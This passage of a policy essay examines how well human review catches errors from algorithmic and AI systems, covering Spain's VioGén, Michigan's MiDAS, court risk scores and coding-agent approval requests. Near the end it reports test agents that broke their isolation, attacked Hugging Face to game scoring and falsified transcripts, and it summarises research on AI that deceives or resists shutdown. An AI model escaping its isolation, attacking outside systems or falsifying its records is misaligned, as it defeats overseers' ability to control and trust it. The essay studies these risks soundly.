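At 83% accuracy, then, a reviewer who fixed one mistake in ten would have to leave at least 98% of the right diagnoses alone. Reviewing gets harder as the software improves, and regular use of the software may make it harder still. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopy. Their detection rate for growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although a single study of this design can't establish that the AI was the cause.

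The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful and assumes that a reviewer can only replace one diagnosis with another. A generalist who cannot name a rare disease may still see that the proposed drug would be dangerous for this patient, or order another test before starting treatment. Doctors also know things not in the file, such as how ill the patient looks or whether the patient has been taking their tablets. A weaker diagnostician with separate information can be a more useful check than a stronger one who reads only the same record as the software.

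Clinicians may notice when a software warning contradicts the patient in front of them, but it takes data on many patients to discover that the warnings are unreliable overall. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

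The American exemption lets developers sell their software without submitting that kind of evidence. Sánchez contrasts advisory tools with an acting system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without needing a specialist to read the images. Before its developer could rely on it, a trial in 900 people had to meet targets agreed for FDA, and the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. A text-based program that suggests diagnoses to a generalist can be used on patients without such a trial because the generalist is supposed to review its suggestions, which they may not be able to do.

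## Spain's VioGén: police officers and a risk score for domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner or ex-partner, the police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. The estimate determines how closely they protect her. Officers can raise the estimate if they think she is in more danger, but they reportedly do so in only about one case in 20. Men have killed women whom the program had rated at low risk.

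A police officer who doubts a forecast can look for more evidence but can't find out whether the forecast is right before deciding, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis can often order another test.

### From questionnaire to protection

VioGén began operating in July 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. Under these rules from Spain's interior ministry, an assessment has four steps:

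1. An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence, such as witnesses and documents, and fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man and her circumstances.
2. The program combines the answers and automatically assigns a risk level: low, medium, high or extreme.
3. The officer can raise the level because of signs that the questionnaire does not cover. The rules give no power to lower it.
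4. The police must immediately apply the protective measures for that level. They also send the result to the judge and the prosecutor.

The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes an earlier version of VioGén with 35 questions, including whether the violence had escalated in the past six months. Some answers, such as those suggesting that the man was suicidal or jealous, counted more than others.

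The program does not use machine learning, and its formula stays the same until officials change it. Some definitions of AI may exclude such a simple tool, but an officer who receives its result must decide whether to accept it, just as someone using a more complex advisory system would.

The table shows how many active cases were at each risk level on 31 October 2026, according to official figures reported in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026). It also shows how soon the police must reassess a case if they learn of no new incident.

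| Risk level | Active cases | Time limit for routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 60 days with court measures in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | 72 hours |

Women rated at extreme risk get round-the-clock police protection, while those with low scores mainly get follow-up calls. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, so they can correct the program only when it underestimates the danger. A high score therefore takes effect almost as it would in a system that acts on its own.

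### What the 95% figure measures

Spanish officials told the New York Times that the police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. The figure seems to come from a 2014 study, which is the source given in both BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* and Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms. The ministry has revised the rules several times since that study. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how officers use the tool.

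Eticas concludes from the figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to it. That may be true, but careful officers would also leave most scores unchanged if most were reasonable.

The figure also differs from the follow rate for wrong outputs, the term that matters for expected harm. Suppose VioGén produces 1,000 scores, 100 of them too low, and officers raise 50. They accept 95% of the scores regardless of which 50 they raise. If all 50 were too low, the follow rate for wrong scores is 50%. If officers choose the 50 at random, they will raise about five of the scores that were too low, and the follow rate for wrong scores will be about 95%.

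Officers fill in the questionnaire, so they can also influence the score before they see it. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger may record an ambiguous threat as a clear one, and then have no reason to change the score. Such a case would be counted as acceptance in the 95% figure.

The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo recommended to the New York Times that officers record their own assessment of the risk before seeing the program's. The ministry could then see how often the program changed their minds.

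### What the killings show about the score

According to the New York Times, current or former partners killed 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after VioGén had assessed them. The ministry would not release their scores, but the newspaper found reports by a Spanish judicial agency that included scores for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of these women as being at low or "negligible" risk. The ministry has since abolished the "negligible" level.

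That is 56% of the sample, but about 83% of all active cases in 2024 had low or negligible scores. If the scores contained no information, roughly 83% of the killings should have involved women at those levels. On these figures, a woman with a higher score was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a low or negligible score. The comparison is rough, because it compares killings from many years with one year's caseload. It may also understate the program's accuracy, since the police protect women with higher scores more closely and may have prevented some killings.

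A score can therefore be informative even when many of the women who are later killed had been rated at low risk, because the low-risk group is so large. Madrid's regional government reported that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had been rated at low risk, and asked for a review of the questionnaires. But the ministry's figures in *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) show that about 89% of active cases in the region were at that level, and four deaths are too few to show whether the questionnaire works.

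The police could lower the threshold for a high rating, but they would need far more officers. If the program moved one in ten of today's low-risk cases to high risk, high-risk cases would rise from about 1,000 to almost 10,000. Francisco Javier Curto, a Civil Guard commander in Seville, told the New York Times that his area gets about 20 new cases a day and doesn't have the staff to protect every victim.

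The word "low" can mislead people even when the estimate is sound. According to ministry figures reported by the newspaper, 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported further harm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score altogether, because an abuser may see the police report itself as a challenge. The ministry abolished the negligible level in 2025, partly because its name, which literally means "no risk detected", did not fit cases that later involved serious attacks.

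### What the killings show about the officers

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her at low risk. The officers accepted the score, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

The New York Times found evidence that might have changed the result. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they said nobody had interviewed them. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. The officers may have trusted the program too much, but they may also have lacked the facts that would have made them doubt it.

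A hurried interview can increase both the error rate and the follow rate, because the program gets poor answers and the officer has little other evidence to check the result against. An officer who repeats the interview or speaks to neighbours is a better safeguard than one who only rereads the completed form.

The score also influenced people who had not taken part in the assessment. Hemid's brother-in-law said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Hemid already had a restraining order, but her family and friends said her husband largely ignored it.

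In another case, it is unclear whether the program or the officers made the mistake. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. He killed her about a month later. The New York Times reports that VioGén rated her risk as negligible and that a judge cited the rating when refusing a restraining order. But Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a National Court judgment from September 2020 that seems to concern the same case. In that account, the algorithm rated the risk as low and the officers reduced it to negligible without further inquiries.

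If the second account is right, human review made the result worse. The court ordered the interior ministry to pay the family 180,000 euros, according to the news agency AFP. The current rules would prevent officers from reducing a score in this way, but they would not have corrected the original "low" rating.

Judges do not always follow the program. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low scores and sometimes finds no danger when the score is medium or high. She uses VioGén as one piece of evidence among several. Medina notes that some Spanish courts grant these orders much more readily than others, but no study has shown how much the scores influence these decisions.

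### The government's defence

The interior ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. According to ministry figures reported by the New York Times, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Men later killed about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system. The ministry also objects to judging the program by the risk scores of women who were later killed, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner.

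Repeat attacks fell sharply, and a standard procedure probably helped, because before VioGén the response depended heavily on the experience of whichever officer was on duty. But the figures compare two periods, so they cannot separate the effect of the score from that of better training, new laws or closer follow-up. They also don't show whether officers catch the program's mistakes, since a system could reduce violence overall even if nobody ever corrected a score.

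Independent researchers have had little chance to study VioGén. Eticas notes that most of the research on it comes from people who helped develop it or who work for the ministry or the police. The ministry did not take up Eticas' offer of a free, confidential audit. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that an external audit could endanger women whose cases are in the system. He also dismissed Eticas' own audit because it did not use VioGén's data, which the ministry has rarely shared.

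The questionnaire is about to change again. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the caretaker interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that the ministry prepared it after reviewing dozens of killings and attempted killings, but that the next government will have to introduce it. Better questions may reduce the error rate, but they won't give officers more time to investigate the answers.

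### Experiments with officials and other professionals

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from one or the other, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three.

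The participants may still have reviewed the advice poorly, since people can also rely too much on human experts. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, regardless of its source. This pattern makes errors against some groups more likely to take effect, and an average follow rate would hide it.

The civil servants did not show the same pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to bias. If so, public events can change the follow rate even when the software and the job stay the same.

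*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found less vigilance among 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

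Discrimination rarely shows in a single case, so it is hard to blame the participants for missing it. A police officer would have the same difficulty noticing if VioGén's questionnaire underestimated the danger to a particular group of women.

### Judges who override

American judges have used risk scores for years to decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence offenders, but they often ignore the scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson examined a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and the effect faded as they returned to their old habits.

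Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that people are reviewing the recommendations well.

In Virginia, judges who received risk scores at sentencing gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as risky because of their age. This may have been a reasonable choice, since many people think that youth should reduce a sentence even if it predicts further crime. People may override a score because they have a different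 aim, as well as because they disagree with its forecast.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, so following the score more often would probably have increased errors in that court.

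*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm did not have.

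A law that requires human review treats all these judges alike. The defendant's protection depends on which one hears the case.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to produce gains when people were better than the AI at the task, and losses when the AI was better.

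One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the evidence from medicine, where doctors given a model more accurate than they were did not match its results. But the average covers very different tasks, and the experiments predate mid-2023, so the average is weak evidence of how a particular official will work with a current system.

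The finding also does not show whether VioGén's officers help. To apply it, the ministry would need to know how accurately officers assess risk without the program and how accurately the program does so without their changes. It has published neither measure. Even if the program were more accurate on average, officers might still improve the results, because the rules let them correct it in only one direction and for reasons the questionnaire does not cover.

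### Green's case against relying on oversight

Legally requiring a human reviewer can itself do harm, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that called for such oversight. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and deciding when to override it. He argues that governments can therefore use the promise of oversight to justify flawed tools without fixing them. When something goes wrong, they can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

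Eticas points out that a 2015 Spanish law requires fully automated decisions by public bodies to be supervised and audited, but does not cover systems in which a person takes part. VioGén is exempt because a police officer formally makes the final decision. But if officers do leave 95% of the scores unchanged, their review may give women little protection, even though it exempts the program from an audit.

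Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The best reply is that people sometimes do catch serious errors, so the first step of Green's argument is too general. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

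Because the workers had information of their own, including what the caller had just told them, they could recognise that a score did not fit the family even without understanding the software. Removing them because most reviewers perform badly would have let more wrong scores take effect.

This reply supports keeping human reviewers in some systems, but it does not show that an agency can assume they will succeed, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. In Allegheny County, researchers were able to compare the displayed scores with corrected ones and see what the workers had done. Spain could run a similar check by having specialists reassess a random sample of VioGén cases, including those in which officers accepted the score.

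### Why there is no standard discount for human review

The evidence from officials gives regulators no basis for giving advisory systems a fixed discount of any size, for instance by assuming that human review prevents half of the harm from wrong outputs.

Workload is one reason. A Spanish police union told the New York Times that, in some places, one officer has more than 100 women to protect. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload increases, so a busy officer might accept a doubtful score that they would otherwise investigate.

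Officials may also find it easier to override a score in one direction than the other, which can favour one kind of error. A VioGén officer who raises a score commits colleagues to more visits and patrols, while accepting the score adds no work. A bail judge often finds it easier to override towards higher risk, because the public may blame the judge for releasing someone who commits another crime but is less likely to notice a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily. A single follow rate for each system would not show whether officials correct scores that are too low as often as scores that are too high.

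Access to other evidence may matter most. The workers in Allegheny County could check the score against a caller's account, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no similar way to see that the AI was discriminating.

In the earlier example of 100 scores that are too low, 50 errors take effect at a police force whose officers catch half of them, and 95 at a force whose officers choose at random which scores to raise. A fixed discount of 50% would be right for the first force but would understate the harm at the second by almost half. Both forces could use the same software under the same rules, so a regulator would have to check how each handles wrong scores, and check again if its staffing changed.

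## Removing the person: Michigan's fraud system and AI agents

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system, MiDAS, to find and punish fraud in its unemployment insurance scheme. The system made many of the fraud findings by itself, and staff took part in others. The state later rechecked both groups and reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone, compared with 44% of those that had gone to an investigator. This is close to a natural experiment on the effect of human review, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

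### How MiDAS found fraud

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only if they receive too much money because of a deliberate false statement or omission. MiDAS could not judge whether anyone had acted deliberately, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with employers' wage reports. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the system divided it equally among the 13 weeks. So someone who worked through April, lost the job and claimed benefits in May would appear to have earned wages in May too. The agency's notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed earnings of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

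MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. If they chose "I needed the money" as the reason, MiDAS found fraud even if they denied giving false information. It also found fraud if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before. These people received email alerts to check their accounts, but the alerts did not mention fraud.

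For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, on top of repayment and interest of 1% a month. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo $7,095 for overpaid benefits and $28,380 as a penalty. If claimants did not pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because staff thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. The contractor treated this reluctance as a defect, although it had protected some claimants.

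### What the state found when it rechecked

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and rechecked the old ones in stages. The Associated Press (2017) reported the result of the first review. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives a halfway figure for the cases with staff involvement, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures for both groups.

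| Findings rechecked | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, halfway | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff involved, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The state rechecked only cases that had ended in a fraud finding. The figures therefore leave out the cases in which investigators cleared someone, where human review did the most good, so we can't conclude from them that investigators halved the error rate.

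The published figures are consistent with investigators following about 14% of MiDAS's wrong outputs or all of them. Suppose MiDAS alone would have made 1,000 fraud findings in the cases that went to investigators, and 850 would have been wrong. If the investigators kept all 150 correct findings and let through 118 wrong ones, the state would later reverse 44% of the remaining findings, and the follow rate for wrong outputs would be 14%. Now suppose the investigators received stronger cases, in which only 440 of MiDAS's 1,000 findings would have been wrong. If they approved everything, the state would also reverse 44% of the findings, but the follow rate would be 100%.

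Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The claimant's explanation may have prevented more mistakes than the investigator's judgement did. But many people in the computer's group had never replied. When the state rechecked the cases, it overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. This policy raised the computer's reversal rate without establishing that each of those claimants had been honest.

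A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversals, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

The reasons for the reversals also cast doubt on the investigators, who had accepted the same weak evidence that led the computer to wrong findings. In 72% of the staff-involved cases that the agency had reversed by May 2017, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

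"Staff involvement" could mean only that an employee applied the same decision rules as the software or recorded that no questionnaire had come back. In the case of a claimant named Hyon Pak, an employee typed in his old answers and opened an investigation, and an automatic process closed it about four hours later. Another employee nevertheless swore that she had decided the case. The agency once estimated that about 15% of its fraud findings might have been automatic in the sense that claimants complained of, but in the final count the computer had decided 64% of the cases.

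The comparison therefore cannot show how much the investigators helped. But their involvement did not reliably prevent wrong findings, since they took part in nearly 10,000 findings that the state later withdrew.

### Lawsuits and the settlement

Claimants sued state officials in federal court in April 2015, and the agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to recheck its findings. Grant Bauserman sued separately for damages in the state courts. He had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and only later accepted that he had done nothing wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for violations of this kind.

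The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people share the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). That averages about $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side.

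The claimants who sued in federal court did worse. The district judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS denied people basic due process, but would not let the five plaintiffs represent everyone else, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. In 2023 an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. In its opinion, published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court stressed that the state took nothing from these four until months or years after it had sent notices explaining how to appeal. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

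Michigan's legislature responded in 2016 with a law requiring human review. According to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015), the law bars penalties for a discrepancy found by a computer unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of intent. An employee who only records that a questionnaire is missing would not seem to meet that standard.

### What action adds to the risk

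A system that acts on its own outputs has a follow rate of 1 because nobody can veto the wrong ones, but acting can also increase other terms in the formula for expected harm. MiDAS usually made its findings overnight, without waiting for staff, and the final count of computer-only cases averages about 1,800 a month. The system kept making the same mistakes for 22 months, while interest accumulated on the earliest wrong findings.

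A delay between decision and harm helps only if someone knows about the decision in time to object. The appeals court gave weight to the claimants' 30 days to protest, but some claimants said they first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refunds. A loan officer who has to approve each refusal at least knows about it before it takes effect.

AI agents can do harm much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, began exchanging messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. The first message came on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July and activity dropped the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR,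 found that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test was scored.

A chatbot that suggested the same attack would have needed a person to carry it out, and most people would have refused. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, so nobody could have reviewed their work step by step as it happened. Even afterwards, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed also contained small falsifications by the agents, which makes it harder to rely on later inspection.

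The agents had been given hacking tasks, and some were accidentally impossible, which seems to have encouraged cheating. Because this setting was unusual, the incident is better evidence of how far agents can get before anyone stops them than of how often ordinary agents misbehave.

### Agents that ask for approval

Many agents ask before they act. A coding agent may propose a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and wait for the user to click "yes". Each proposal is formally advice, because a person decides whether to run it. But a user may see hundreds of these requests in a day, and refusing them slows the work.

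Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Like the 95% rate at which Spanish police reportedly accept VioGén scores, this rate does not measure how often people accept a bad request or a wrong score.

Anthropic also tested that directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is often called approval fatigue.

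The follow rate for these dangerous commands was therefore about 86%. At that rate, an agent that asks for permission does nearly as much harm per use as one that acts alone. By the earlier arithmetic, an advisory system does more total harm than an acting one once it has about 1.2 times as many uses, compared with 20 times at a follow rate of 5%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which it began doing in August 2026. The check had blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%). But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed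 in other ways, much as Michigan's groups did.

If these results hold up, replacing the person with a better check can make an agent safer. MiDAS had no such check. The automated check in the experiment still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some of those plans over taste rather than safety. Still, people may oversee an agent more effectively if it asks them one meaningful question instead of 50 trivial ones.

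Users can also change whether an agent advises or acts. About half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had created a standing rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allow almost any code to run. The developer may have shipped a system that requires the user's approval before it acts, but the user can turn that requirement off with one click. A regulator that classified the product by its original settings would miss this change. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly avoid the problem by treating an agent's linked steps as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose.

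### A framework that puts an adviser above an agent

Some newer risk frameworks consider autonomy alongside other properties. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose one, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for organisations that build their own agents. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 puts the system in the highest of three tiers, so that low scores elsewhere cannot cancel out a serious risk.

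The framework's worked examples include decision-support tools, such as software that advises doctors, and transaction agents, which can make purchases and payments.

| | Decision support | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 2 |
| Average of all twelve | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Tier | High | Medium |

Liu and her co-authors put the adviser in the high tier only because some of these tools handle regulated medical or financial records. The same tool would drop to the medium tier if it used only public data. Those records justify strict security against leaks and misuse, but they have little to do with whether a doctor follows bad advice. None of the twelve dimensions measures how often people act on the output.

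The transaction agent's scores look too low. In the framework's rubric, a 1 for authority to act means "read-only or advisory", and a 3 means full authority to execute transactions. An agent that makes payments by itself should presumably score 3, which would put it in the high tier too. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative, so the example is weak evidence that advisers are riskier than agents. The rule behind the example is more persuasive, because having a human make the decision doesn't reduce some of a system's other dangers.

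### The case for building advisers instead of agents

Some AI safety researchers think developers should prefer AI advisers to agents because of what a very capable agent might do. This argument dates back at least to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted agents with what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He thought highly capable AI could work the same way, and that much of the concern about AI pursuing the wrong goals would then not apply.

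Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that training AI to achieve goals, or to imitate and please people, could produce systems that deceive their developers or resist being shut down. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system would give a probability when the evidence supports several explanations.

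Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for research and as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. In this role it would be an acting system, even though it only answers questions.

Critics of tool AI argue that keeping a person between the plan and the action may not protect anyone. In *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that people can easily judge a driving route but not a plan too complex for them to understand. If a system designs a new drug by a method no chemist can follow, the chemist who makes the drug relies almost completely on the system.

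A capable adviser's forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system that developers reward for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that people will fulfil. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed rewarding the system only for answers that nobody reads before the outcome is known. That removes the incentive to influence people, but people can still act on the answers they do read.

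Competition is another obstacle. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies would favour agents because waiting for people is slow and expensive. Michigan had already made that choice when it automated its fraud findings. Turning an adviser into an agent can also be technically simple, since a developer only has to connect its answers to a program that carries them out.

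The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. Scientist AI is meant to prevent a system from choosing its answers to achieve its own aims, which would be a major safety gain if the design works. It would do less to prevent mistakes and misuse. A well-calibrated system might have shown the Michigan agency that averaged wages were weak evidence of fraud, but it could still have penalised everyone whose estimated probability of fraud was above 50%.

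## Mushroom guides, flight charts and a newspaper column: liability for wrong information

A risk tier sets a developer's duties before anyone is hurt, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. Long before chatbots, courts had to decide whether suppliers of wrong information should pay when people acted on it and were harmed. They have usually protected publishers of books and newspapers, but several American courts have treated inaccurate flight charts much like faulty machinery. A person made the last decision in all of these cases, so human involvement can't explain why the results differ.

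The main question in most of these cases was whether strict product liability applied. Under this rule, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every care. If a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the customer doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory made a mistake. The usual reasons for the rule are that the producer can spread the cost through its prices and insurance, and that customers would struggle to prove what went wrong. Where strict liability does not apply, an injured person normally has to prove both that the other side owed them a duty to take care and that it was careless.

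### The mushroom encyclopedia

In 1988, two people in California went picking wild mushrooms and used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe. They picked and cooked death caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poison Mushroom Victim Saved by Liver Transplant*. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, claiming that its information on identifying the deadliest species was wrong. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

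A federal appeals court ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Judge Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He accepted that strict liability spreads the cost of injuries, but thought applying it to words would do too much harm, because authors who had to pay for honest mistakes might stop sharing their ideas.

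The mushroom pickers suggested a narrower rule covering only books that give practical instruction for dangerous activities. Sneed replied that he could not draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life. This is the weaker part of his opinion, since judges routinely draw such lines, and he drew a similar one himself when he distinguished the encyclopedia from a flight chart.

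The claim for carelessness failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in the books it publishes. Putnam also didn't have to print a warning that the book might be incomplete, since it would have had to check the text to know what to warn about. But Sneed noted that a publisher can take on a duty to check. In an earlier case, a court had held *Good Housekeeping* liable over a faulty product because the magazine had examined the product and given it a seal of approval.

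AI developers can rely on this part of the ruling less than Putnam could, because Putnam only sold someone else's text, whereas a chatbot developer built the system that writes the answer. A developer that advertises its medical answers as tested by doctors also begins to resemble *Good Housekeeping*.

### The flight charts

The American company Jeppesen turned government data into charts that pilots use to find and approach airports. Several crashes led to lawsuits over those charts.

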